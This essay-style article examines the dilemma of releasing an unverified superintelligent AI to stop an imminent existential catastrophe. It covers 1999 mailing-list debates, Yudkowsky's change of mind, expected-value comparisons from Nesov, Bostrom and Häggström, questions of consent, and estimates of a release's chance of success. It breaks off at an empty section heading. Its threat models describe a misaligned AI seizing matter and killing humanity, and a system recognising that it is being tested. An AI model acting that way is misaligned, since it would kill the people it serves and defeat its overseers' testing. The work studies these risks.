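# Releasing an Unverified AI to Avert Imminent Existential Catastrophe

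## The dilemma and its origins

Whether to release an unverified AI to avert an imminent existential catastrophe is a problem in the ethics of risk. Something is about to destroy humanity, every ordinary remedy has failed, and the only option left is an AI powerful enough to stop the destruction but not shown to be safe. The problem goes back to debates in the late 1990s among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. At the time, many of them feared nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular-scale machines.

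Suppose microscopic machines that can build copies of themselves from any matter have escaped. Their number doubles every few hours, and no weapon or barrier slows them. They will consume every living thing on Earth within days, an outcome called "grey goo". One laboratory has a finished but untested AI that is far more intelligent than any human. Somebody has to decide whether to switch it on, but its builders do not know what it will do. It may design a countermeasure within the hour and serve humanity well from then on. It may also stop the goo only because it wants the same matter for its own purposes, and then kill everyone itself.

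An *existential catastrophe*, which many writers call "doom", is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The grey goo would be one, and so would a tyranny that no later generation could overthrow, even though people would survive it.

An AI is *aligned* if its goals lead it to act as its makers and humanity would want, and *misaligned* if they do not. Older texts use the terms "Friendly" and "unFriendly", from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early attempt to describe the design of a benevolent AI. Alignment is separate from ability, so a misaligned system might still be excellent at stopping the goo.

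*Verification* means establishing that a system is safe, whether by proof, by testing or by understanding its design. All three are hard. A proof needs an exact definition of "safe". Tests show only how a system behaves under test, and a sufficiently clever system might recognise that it is being tested. Few people can work out from a complicated design how the system will behave in conditions it has never met. An *unverified* AI is one that has the power to change the world's course and that nobody has shown to be safe, though it may be perfectly aligned.

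*Release* means letting the system act on the world with enough freedom to avert the catastrophe. To stop the goo, the AI would have to design and build machines too quickly for any human supervisor to follow, and the freedom to do that would also let it do harm.

### The forecast of 1999

The dilemma took shape on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would help found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, was then working on a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and improves its own design until it is far more intelligent. He and others on the list called the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence the Singularity and the resulting beings Powers.

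In January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) expected nanotechnology to arrive before AI. *Major Technologies* predicted that its earliest uses would be entirely destructive, with researchers naively publishing their results and someone reducing the Earth to grey goo. Yudkowsky saw humanity's main hope in a "quick kill via AI", which meant attempting a Singularity as soon as nanotechnology could produce the hardware for a seed AI, before anything went wrong. He thought even that would probably come too late, because the AIs would need months of debugging and somebody would destroy the Earth in the meantime. His argument already treated checking the AI as a delay that increased the risk of extinction.

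*RE: Major Technologies* (Brown, 1999), a reply by another member of the list, preserves Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a war. He expected nanoweapons to be more destructive than nuclear ones and to give an advantage to whoever struck first, and a state could develop them with less visible preparation. The mutual threat of retaliation would therefore not keep the peace, and a nuclear power that felt threatened might attack before its rival was ready. He thought defensive machines might cope with an accident but would always lose to military designs.

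In March 1999 Yudkowsky put numbers on this, which den Otter quoted and disputed in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999) on the 25th. Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superintelligence was 2020, and that the nanotechnological war would come before 2015. On his most optimistic estimate, his own project, Elisson, would succeed in 2006, but the war might come as early as 2003. He said this was why he was not being "picky" about what kind of Singularity he would accept. On his central dates the AI would arrive at least five years after the war, so only haste could save anyone. He ruled out making a human being the first Power on similar grounds. That required nanotechnology far beyond what one person would need to destroy the world, and would not be possible until 2025 at the earliest, or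 more realistically 2040.

Den Otter replied to Yudkowsky that superintelligence was more dangerous than nanoweapons. He argued that nanoweapons were fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas a superintelligence would have everyone entirely at its mercy. He proposed to leave for Mars and to delay the Singularity by almost any means until he could become a Power himself. Yudkowsky (1999), answering in the same thread, put the probability of the Mars colony at effectively zero. He added that if only one human could ever become a Power, each person's chance was one in six billion and everyone had a reason to sabotage everyone else. He preferred a Power to the goo, since a Power might turn out benevolent and the goo could not. He concluded that, almost regardless of how likely a hostile AI was compared with a benevolent one, people had the best absolute chance of getting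 what they wanted by creating an AI as fast as possible.

Later the same day, Yudkowsky (1999) called the chance that the AI would be benevolent a "fifty-fifty coinflip". Even after allowing for everything that had to go right first, he judged this outcome ten times as likely as all other happy outcomes combined. If the total chance of survival was 30%, the AI accounted for about 27 percentage points and everything else for about 3. A coinflip yields 27% only if there is about a 55% chance that the AI is run at all, which is hard to reconcile with a central forecast in which the war comes first. For the figures to fit, "probably less" has to mean well below 30%. He presented all of these as personal estimates.

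Others on the list doubted the premise about doom. Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, gave humanity a very good chance of surviving the new technologies even without an early AI, although he too favoured building one. Burkhead (1999), in the same thread, thought the whole discussion out of touch with reality and complained that nobody was checking such ideas against how the world actually works. In reply, Yudkowsky (1999), on 29 March, asked why, if a 1% chance of the Earth's destruction was obviously possible, it should not be 10%, 70% or 95%. He added that no "protective field" guarded humanity from its own mistakes. That is true, and it answers anyone who thinks extinction impossible, but it is no reason to choose 70% over 10%. No nanotechnological war had occurred by the end of 2015. One miss cannot refute a forecast that gave humanity up to a 30% chance of survival. The fact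 that nobody had built the weapons is stronger evidence against the forecast, because his argument for the war assumed that they would soon exist.

A second dispute, about the AI's motives, better explains why Yudkowsky saw no need to be picky. In December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) had argued that if an action was objectively moral, superintelligent beings would be bound by the same reasoning as anyone else; if morality did not bind them, there was "a REAL problem". The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that he saw no reason why great intelligence should rule out wickedness, since many clever humans are wicked. He returned to the point in the thread about the forecast. In *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Bostrom (1999) wrote that if a superintelligence were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could die unless people had been wise enough to make sure that it was ethical.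 This is an objection to prioritizing speed, since careful design might change the odds of the coinflip, but not to the forecast of war.

At this stage Yudkowsky still favoured speed. When den Otter called the plan to build a seed AI and hope for benevolence reckless to the point of suicidal, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI*, replied that he had used almost the same words about attempts to slow the Singularity down. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) turned the forecast into a programme with a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005. He chose these dates as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, without claiming that an AI was likely by then. He defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. Under this definition, an AI that killed every human but survived would not have been a complete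 failure, though Yudkowsky added that billions of deaths would probably count as a partial one. Someone who values superintelligence this much for its own sake has less to lose from releasing the wrong one.

### The change of mind

By January 2001, Yudkowsky's position had shifted. In *Re: Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he still called AI the only path to survival and still saw no way for nanotechnology to develop without ending in a short war. But he now wrote humanity's chance as a product of three probabilities: that AI comes before nanotechnology, that a Friendly AI is possible at all, and that the first group to create an AI succeeds in making it Friendly. If each had, say, a 70% chance, humanity would survive about one time in three. The third factor was new. In 1999 he had treated the AI's benevolence as a coinflip, but now it depended partly on how well its creators did their work, which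 gave them a reason to do it well. He also believed that he knew how to make an AI Friendly.

That confidence collapsed late in 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realizing what they would really have done, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. He had long accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he had assumed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would follow and would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he began writing about Friendly AI, failure did not feel like a real possibility to him, and he had not grasped that "Nature was allowed to kill me". Yudkowsky (2004) admitted in a message to another mailing list that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

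Much of the essay concerns the careful arguments he had built for going ahead at full speed without complete knowledge. He saw afterwards that the risk he had justified would have killed him. Having the best available project would not have protected him, because he was not "being graded on a curve". He also noticed that AI researchers who warned that careless rivals would overtake a careful project seemed to fear those rivals without seeing their own mistakes as a real possibility. When he explained that only a small fraction of possible designs are safe, they asked how he could be sure that they would not win the lottery. He concluded that only refusing to proceed without positive knowledge that it was safe could have saved him. This rule is discussed under "Who decides, and whether a rule should forbid release".

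The deadline outlasted the old plan. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so whoever insisted on safety would probably not finish first. Another commenter replied that getting there sooner is pointless unless one can offer a better outcome than the competitor. In this exchange, the threat to be outrun had changed from grey goo to somebody else's AI.

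The essay is strong evidence about how people come to believe they must take such a gamble, but it is weaker as an answer to the dilemma itself. A person who refuses to step on ground that may hide a landmine can normally stand still, whereas in the grey-goo case standing still is also fatal. Yudkowsky's earlier self had never been in that position, because the war he forecast was some years away, which left time to make an AI safer.

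### The argument for release

Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

1. **The catastrophe is nearly certain and near.** Without the AI, humanity will almost surely perish before anyone can verify the system. The 1999 forecast fell short of this, with a chance of doom of 70% or more spread over years. Two sections examine the premise, "The conjunction fallacy and predictions of near-term doom" and "How reliable warnings of imminent catastrophe have been".

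2. **The AI has some chance of averting it.** Yudkowsky's coinflip was one guess at the odds of benevolence. Whether an unverified system deserves anything like so high a figure is the subject of "How likely an unverified AI is to avert the catastrophe".

3. **A failed release is no worse than the catastrophe.** If the goo and a hostile AI both leave everyone dead, failure seems to cost nothing extra. "Whether a failed release could be worse than the catastrophe" deals with outcomes for which this does not hold, and with who besides present-day humans might bear the cost.

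4. **No other action exists.** In the same January post in which he pinned his hopes on AI, Yudkowsky also listed ways to prevent nanotechnological destruction: strict security at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, researchers working in groups of three, truth tests for everyone and, though he thought it unlikely, the equipment itself on the Moon beside a nuclear weapon. People who believe that only one option remains may have others, which "Whether there is really no other action" considers.

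If all four premises hold, release offers some hope and refusal offers almost none. The argument for release then works even if the chance of rescue in the second premise is very small. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, set it at 1% in an example discussed in "The expected-value comparison". The argument therefore depends heavily on the other three premises. If the catastrophe is merely probable, release also risks the futures in which humanity would have survived anyway, and a 1% chance of rescue may no longer be worth taking.

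## The expected-value comparison

A short calculation shows how likely the catastrophe has to be before a small chance of rescue is worth taking. It compares the *expected value* of releasing the AI with that of withholding it. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The option with the higher expected value is the better bet.

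Let d be the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody releases the AI, and s the probability that releasing it averts the catastrophe and ends well. On a scale where the catastrophe is worth 0, let V be the value of a successful release, W the value of surviving without release, and F the value of a failed release.

### The release inequality

If nobody releases the AI, humanity survives with probability 1 − d, which is worth W, and otherwise perishes, which is worth 0. Refusal therefore has an expected value of (1 − d)W. A release succeeds with probability s and fails with probability 1 − s, so its expected value is sV + (1 − s)F. Release is the better bet when

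sV + (1 − s)F > (1 − d)W

In the simplest case, all survival is equally good and a hostile AI kills everyone, as the goo would. Setting V and W to 1 and F to 0 reduces the condition for release to s > 1 − d, or equivalently d > 1 − s. The less likely the AI is to turn out well, the more certain one must be of the catastrophe to justify releasing it. If the AI has a 50% chance of turning out well, as Yudkowsky thought in 1999, the catastrophe must be more than 50% likely. If the AI's chance is 10%, the catastrophe must be more than 90% likely, and if it is 1%, more than 99%.

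The reason is easier to see in the cases where the decision changes the result. Suppose the AI is as likely to turn out well when the alarm is false as when it is real. Release saves a doomed humanity with probability ds, and destroys a humanity that would have survived with probability (1 − d)(1 − s). The first probability is larger exactly when d exceeds 1 − s. In practice, the AI's chances should be somewhat better after a false alarm, because it has no catastrophe to stop and only needs to be harmless. This lowers the threshold for release a little, mostly for a system that is more likely to be incompetent than hostile.

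The period that d covers should end when somebody could have verified the AI or built a safer one, since people would then face a different choice. If the danger is constant, a 70% chance of doom over fifteen years amounts to about 8% in any single year. Anyone comparing release today with one more year of testing should therefore count the risk of waiting as 8%, not 70%. The calculations below keep F at 0; "Whether a failed release could be worse than the catastrophe" covers the cases in which it is not.

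### A 1% chance against near-certain doom

The argument for release succeeds with the numbers Vladimir Nesov chose in a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that people should use a plan known to have a 1% chance of a good outcome if doom were otherwise 99.9% probable. Release would raise humanity's chance from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold improvement that still leaves a 99% chance that humanity dies.

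The advantage disappears quickly as d falls. At 99%, the two options are equal. At 98%, humanity has a 2% chance of surviving if it does nothing, and release cuts that chance in half. Somebody who puts d at 99.9% is claiming that one such alarm in a thousand is false, whereas 98% means one in fifty. The case for release depends on telling these two rates apart in an emergency, probably without earlier examples to learn from.

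Nesov stressed the word "know", and later explained that he did not mean a plan that someone only hoped might work. He was answering Shane Legg, who wanted to make the first powerful system as safe as possible in the time available. Legg preferred a first superintelligent machine that would only probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. Nesov replied that people who do their best without understanding the problem do not get even a 1% chance of success. He compared them to someone who has found 100 bits of a 150-bit key and gains nothing from finding ten more at the last minute. He also thought it would be very strange to have a plan with a knowable 1% chance, because anyone who understood the problem that well could probably find a plan that was almost sure to work.

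An expected-value calculation treats a guessed chance the same as a known one, so Nesov's distinction has to be reflected in the value of s. If someone claims that a plan has a 1% chance of success, but there is a 10% chance that the claim is right and a 90% chance that the plan is worthless, then s is 0.1%. If the catastrophe is 99.9% likely without release, releasing the AI is then no better than doing nothing. "How likely an unverified AI is to avert the catastrophe" discusses what value of s is justified for such a system.

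### Ordinary death in place of the catastrophe

The same comparison can favour a very dangerous release even when no catastrophe is imminent. Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He points out that people will also die if nothing is released. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves radically. A superintelligence that worked as intended might bring about that improvement.

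His simplest model, which he calls "go/no-go", allows only two choices: launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age of a little over 30, rounded for simplicity. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate people would live for 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

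(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

This is the release inequality with s = 1 − x, V = 1,400, W = 40 and F = 0. No catastrophe threatens, so d is also 0, and the case for release comes instead from ordinary mortality, which makes W much smaller than V. A person who dies after 40 years loses 97% of the life that the AI might have given. In this comparison, ageing has the same effect as a 97% chance of immediate catastrophe would have if survivors could expect to live 1,400 years.

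Bostrom also gives a general version. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. A launch raises expected life, adjusted for quality, when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good as it is now, the limit rises from 97% to nearly 99%. It cannot rise much further, because the length of that life already puts it close to 100%.

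Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, an analogy he prefers to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient may live for some months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. The operation carries a much higher risk of death on the table, but success brings many more years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much the patient cares about distant years, and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

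The surgery analogy fits a world threatened by grey goo better than it fits the present one. A heart patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind, and so does a person who dies of old age, but a failed launch leaves nobody. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a study of how the risk of death affects people's impatience, similarly notes that people whose preferences are not purely selfish can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction. If the goo is about to kill everyone anyway, this difference disappears, because nobody would be left behind without a launch either.

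The case for release can therefore rest on a high d, as Nesov's does, or on a V much larger than W, as Bostrom's does. Someone who accepts both premises can make the case with a much lower d and a V much closer to W. The following table gives the values that d must exceed if F is 0.

| Chance of success (s) | V = W | V = 2W | V = 35W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | release wins at any d |
| 10% | 90% | 80% | release wins at any d |
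| 1% | 99% | 98% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 96.5% |

The last column uses Bostrom's ratio of 1,400 to 40. At that ratio, a system with a 10% chance of turning out well is worth releasing even when no catastrophe is imminent. Anyone who finds this absurd has reason to examine the ratio.

### What the 97% depends on

The highest tolerable risk is 97% mostly because the comparison is between releasing AI now and never releasing it. People who survive without releasing today's AI may later build a safer one, and W should include the value of that prospect. If the unit is the 40 years that a person can now expect to live, a successful launch is worth V = 35. If waiting gives people an 85% chance of living to see a safe AI, W is roughly 0.85 × 35 + 0.15 × 1, or about 30. At Bostrom's death rate of one in 40 a year, 85% of people would still be alive after six and a half years, so this assumes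 a safe AI is about that far off. Release then has the higher expected value only if s exceeds 30/35, which lowers the highest tolerable risk to about 14%.

Bostrom knows that the choice is rarely between releasing an AI now and never releasing it, and most of his paper is about how long to wait. "Whether there is really no other action" describes those results. A W of 30 makes little difference when the catastrophe is nearly certain, because few people would survive to enjoy the safer AI. With Nesov's probabilities, release is worth 0.01 × 35 = 0.35 and refusal is worth 0.001 × 30 = 0.03, so release is still worth more than ten times as much.

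The 97% limit also depends on people valuing a year of life equally whenever it comes. Many economists *discount* the future, counting a benefit as worth less the later it arrives. At 3% a year, which Bostrom uses as his medium rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, and most of the 1,400 years become nearly worthless. Discounting at this rate alone lowers the limit in the go/no-go comparison from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72%.

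Risk aversion has a smaller effect with Bostrom's figures. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. People who would refuse it value each additional year less than the one before. Bostrom models this with a standard formula, in which the value of x years is proportional to x^(1 − γ), and takes a typical γ of 0.26 from health research. Someone with this γ would need about a 60% chance of winning to accept the gamble. But the prospect of 1,400 years is so large that the same person would accept a 93% risk of death to get it, if only the number of years mattered.

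| Assumptions, with no other catastrophe threatening (d = 0) | Highest risk at which release still has the greater expected value |
|---|---|
| Now or never, all years count equally | 97% |
| The same, with risk aversion (γ = 0.26) | 93% |
| The same without risk aversion, future discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Success adds only 20 years to the expected 40, no discounting | 33% |
| A safer AI may come later (W = 30, V = 35) | 14% |

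The estimates of γ come from choices between ordinary lifespans, so applying them to a life of 1,400 years extrapolates far beyond the data. If γ is 1 or more, the formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, and no risk of it is acceptable. Few people can hold that position consistently, because it would also rule out crossing the street for any benefit other than a lower risk of death.

Neither correction matters much in the grey-goo case. The goo arrives within days, so there is little to discount before the decision takes effect. Risk aversion makes no difference when the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction, and survival is equally good whichever choice leads to it. Even the most cautious person would then prefer a 1% chance of survival to a 0.1% chance. Risk aversion starts to matter when someone gives up a life that is already good for a chance at a much longer one.

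### Existing people and future generations

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. An *impersonal* view also counts the lives of everyone who might exist later. Bostrom writes in a note at the top of the online version that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it out to keep the text from growing even longer. He adds that a verdict on the best timing, all things considered, would have to include other important factors.

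The omission has a large effect on the 97% figure. In earlier work Bostrom conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in the future. Suppose each of them would live for 70 years whether or not anybody launches a superintelligence now. Extinction would then prevent about 7 × 10¹⁷ years of life. A successful launch would give 8 billion living people an extra 1,360 years each, or about 10¹³ years in total. The highest tolerable risk falls to about 1 in 64,000. Different guesses about the future would change this figure, but only extreme ones would bring it anywhere near 97%.

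Nesov's example gives the same result on an impersonal view, which also counts future generations. The goo would destroy those generations along with present ones, so including them multiplies V and W by about the same enormous factor. The impersonal view gives strong reasons against risking humanity's survival to defeat ageing, but equally strong reasons to take a tenfold better chance of survival when extinction is nearly certain.

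The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the omission itself. In *Full speed ahead!*, his response to Bostrom's paper, he writes that an author is responsible for which analysis he publishes first and which he postpones, particularly if superintelligence may arrive before the second one. He suspects that the restriction to existing people will let Bostrom disown a conclusion that readers will take as advice. Bostrom states that his analysis implies no particular policy, but he also summarizes it with the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is hard to read as anything but a recommendation.

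Häggström's other objection holds even if only living people count. Many of them care about what happens after their deaths, and a calculation of their own years of life leaves this out. Bostrom discusses concern for others and expects its effects to roughly cancel, since grandparents might accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people might want to hurry for the sake of their parents. But these relatives are all alive today, and a person who wants humanity to continue would lose something in a failed launch that no relative's longer life would make up for. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a life of a thousand years. He regards overriding such people on the grounds that they misunderstand what they really want as paternalism, and as an especially bad kind when it brings a high chance that everyone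 dies.

### Risking everything

The problem predates Bostrom's paper. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) introduces it with a much smaller bet. A passenger is in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Refusing is also correct under the release inequality, because five minutes is about one part in four million of a remaining life of 40 years, which makes the 1% risk some 40,000 times too high.

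Häggström compares the driver to the head of an AI company deciding whether to release a new model. He grants that the model may do far more good than ending a taxi ride five minutes sooner. But eight billion people are at risk instead of four people, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and the company has not asked the people it endangers. He concludes that the company has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

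If the bridge were collapsing behind the taxi, the passengers would want the driver to jump at much worse odds than 1%. The example is therefore an argument against releasing the AI for profit or convenience, or to extend people's lives if they value the additional centuries less than Bostrom's model implies. It is a much weaker argument against release in a real emergency, though a driver who wrongly believes that the bridge is collapsing is as dangerous as an impatient one.

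A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which seems far too many for a commercial product. Häggström gives this figure serious weight but does not treat it as proof that the risk is forbidden, because the calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Decision theorists still disagree about whether such calculations are valid. Häggström sees no reason to worry about a probability as small as 10⁻³⁰, which is lower than the chance that crossing a street starts a global catastrophe.

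The case for release can also become a wager of this kind. If a successful AI is worth a million times as much as survival without one, a chance of success slightly above one in a million justifies release even when no catastrophe is imminent. A commenter under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* described the opposite wager, in which losing the universe would be so bad that people should work on safe AI whatever the probabilities. Nesov's example needs neither wager, because the stakes are the same on both sides of his comparison and only the chances differ.

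Somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much. Häggström describes a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of extinction they would accept for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save it from them. If V equals W, a 2% risk is worth taking if the other threats pose a risk above 2% and a safe AI would remove them. Häggström doesn't give an exact figure for himself, but says it lies far above 10⁻³⁰ and well below the present risk, which he judges to be a double-digit percentage.

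He warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them. Repeated alarms create a similar problem. If people answer every apparently near-certain catastrophe by releasing an AI with a 1% chance of turning out well, the first false alarm has a 99% chance of ending humanity, so the policy's value depends on how reliable the alarms are.

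### Who gains and who dies

An average over the whole population hides conflicts between its members. Bostrom notes that old, sick, poor and unhappy people have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. In the go/no-go model this hardly matters as long as every year counts equally. The highest tolerable risk is 99.6% for somebody with five years left and about 95% for somebody with 75. If both discount the future at 3% and face a constant death rate, the limits fall to about 87% for the first person and 29% for the second. A launch with a 50% risk would then be acceptable for the first person but not for the second, and it would expose both to the risk.

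A *prioritarian* view, which gives extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, favours an earlier launch in this conflict. Bostrom rejects one argument against this, that a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. On that argument, the old would have little to gain, while the young could lose the decades still due to them. He replies that people may undervalue late years only because illness and loneliness now tend to come with them. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

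Critics on LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, raised a harder problem about distribution. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can more generally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. One critic pointed out that the go/no-go model therefore doesn't distinguish between a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a deal in which 97% of people certainly die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that deal abhorrent. Yet for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive, while the 3% who survive the deal could rebuild humanity.

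Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, given its assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He said it ignores many things that matter, such as who bears the losses. He added that one might object to killing a random part of the population without objecting in the same way to letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes were equal. The deal also leaves people with very unequal lives, whereas the gamble gives them all the same fate. The critic accepted the first correction but answered that the more elaborate models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, one of them implies that we should launch while it is still 32%.

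The objection shows that a longer life expectancy does not by itself make it permissible to launch a superintelligence. Bostrom concedes this in his reply. He distinguishes killing people from allowing progress, but the distinction would help only if launching a superintelligence were more like allowing progress. A launch is at least a deliberate act by identifiable people who know that it may kill everyone.

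The objection loses most of its force when the victims were about to die anyway. With Nesov's numbers, and the AI's chances independent of the alarm, release saves a doomed humanity in about 1% of cases and kills one that would have survived in about 0.1%. Suppose somebody thinks it k times as bad to destroy humanity as to let it perish. Release is then justified only when

ds > k(1 − d)(1 − s)

Nesov's example passes with any k up to about 10. With k at 10, a person needs to be about 99.9% sure of the catastrophe, instead of 99%, before releasing a system with a 1% chance of success. A moral difference between killing and letting die therefore raises the required certainty without ruling out release.

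### Consent

The taxi driver asks the passengers for permission, and Häggström considers whether an AI company must likewise ask everybody it puts at risk. He finds that medicine's rule of informed consent is hard to apply on this scale. If each person has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead, and the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop. If a majority can overrule the rest, some people face the risk without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this should no longer be called informed consent. Häggström therefore looks for democratic consent instead, through elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and the voters understand it. He thinks that nothing like this exists.

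In his response to Bostrom, Häggström sets the minimum for consent at a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shocking that the paper does not address consent at all. The omission is conspicuous given the surgery analogy, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. Humanity is also not a single patient. Its members want different things, and operating on all of them would impose the risk on people who are healthy and content as well as on those who are desperate.

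There is no time for a world vote if the catastrophe is only days away. The closest medical analogy is an unconscious patient who will die without immediate treatment. Doctors may treat such a patient on the assumption that the patient would consent, and most people would probably consent to releasing the AI if it made their survival ten times more likely. Keeping the AI switched off in that situation is no more consensual, because whoever does so is also deciding for everybody. When no catastrophe threatens, keeping it off leaves people with the lives they already expected, so whoever wants to release it has the greater need to ask for their consent.

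Presumed consent is also more limited than it seems. People who would accept releasing an AI that gives them a 1% chance of survival when catastrophe is otherwise 99.9% likely have not agreed to release it when catastrophe is 98% likely, since it would then halve their chance of survival. They would also be consenting to the bet as described by the person deciding whether to release the AI, with no time to check that description.

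## How likely an unverified AI is to avert the catastrophe

The chance that a release succeeds, s, is the hardest part of that description to check. Nobody has released a system of this kind, so there is no record of past releases to estimate s from. An estimate has to come from answers to smaller questions about the AI's goals and abilities.

### The factors of s

A release succeeds only if the AI is aligned enough to help, is able to stop this particular catastrophe and can do so in the time left. Let a be the probability that it is aligned enough, b the probability that an aligned system has the ability, and c the probability that an aligned and able system finishes in time. Then

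s = a × b × c

In the grey-goo case, suppose a is 0.5, as in Yudkowsky's 1999 coinflip. Suppose b is 0.3, because machines that double every few hours may defeat even a very intelligent opponent, and c is 0.8. Then s = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12, and d must exceed 88% to satisfy the simplest case of the release inequality. Considering only the AI's motives would put the threshold at 50%.

"Aligned enough" leaves room for flaws. An AI that saved humanity and then managed its affairs rather clumsily could still count as a success.

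The multiplication goes wrong if b is the chance that the system is able, whether or not it is aligned. Suppose the laboratory does not know which of two systems it has built. The modest one has a 90% chance of being aligned and a 10% chance of being able to stop the goo. The powerful one has a 10% chance of being aligned and a 50% chance of being able. If both are equally likely, the averages are 50% and 30%, as before. But the modest system succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072 and the powerful one with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, so s is only 0.056 and d must exceed 94.4%. Multiplying the averages makes s too high here because the system more likely to be aligned is less likely to be able. It can also make s too low, if builders who get the goals right also tend to get the engineering right.

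Releasing the AI early affects all the factors. It gives the AI more time to work, which raises c, but c cannot exceed 1, so in the first example s can rise from 0.12 to at most 0.15. The builders also lose weeks in which they would have found faults in the AI's goals and engineering faults that might make it fail at the task. The same people, using many of the same tests, would have found both kinds of fault. If skipping this work cuts a to 0.3 and b to 0.2, s is at most 0.06, and the threshold for release rises to at least 94%.

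Releasing the AI without further testing makes sense when the delay would almost certainly make it too late. If another month of testing cut c, the chance of finishing in time, to 10%, s would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.5%. Releasing it now would keep c at 0.8, and s would be 4.8% even with the lower values of a and b.

### A known chance and a hopeful guess

The 1% in Nesov's example was a known chance. In a later comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he contrasted it with "maybe it'll work, dunno".

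If a plan's chance of success is known to be 1%, like the chance of drawing the one winning ticket out of a hundred, further study won't change it. A guessed 1% is usually an average over possibilities that nobody has yet told apart. For example, a plan might have a 2% chance of resting on a sound idea, in which case it works half the time, and a 98% chance of being worthless. Its overall chance of success is also 1%, and somebody who has to decide at once should treat it the same as a plan with a known 1% chance.

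The plans differ if there is time to test whether the idea is sound. Let d be 98%, so humanity has a 2% chance of surviving if nobody releases anything. The plan with the known 1% chance is then never worth using. Under the other plan, the builders can test the idea, release the AI if the idea is sound, and otherwise hold it back. This gives humanity a chance of 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 3%. Uncertainty about whether an idea is sound is therefore a reason to investigate for as long as the emergency allows.

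People also use "1%" loosely to mean "small". When d is 99.9%, release is justified if the true chance is 1% but not if it is 0.01%, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference. Nesov asked those who proposed quicker routes to a safe AI why they believed these had any chance of working, and how they knew that this belief was not wishful thinking. These questions apply even more to builders in an emergency, because they badly want their plan to work.

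Another commenter, thomblake, pointed out that even a mathematical proof gives only some degree of confidence in the finished system. He therefore counted a carefully studied design with a 1% chance as a real design for a safe AI, whereas he treated the chance for a design nobody has studied as unknown.

### The small target

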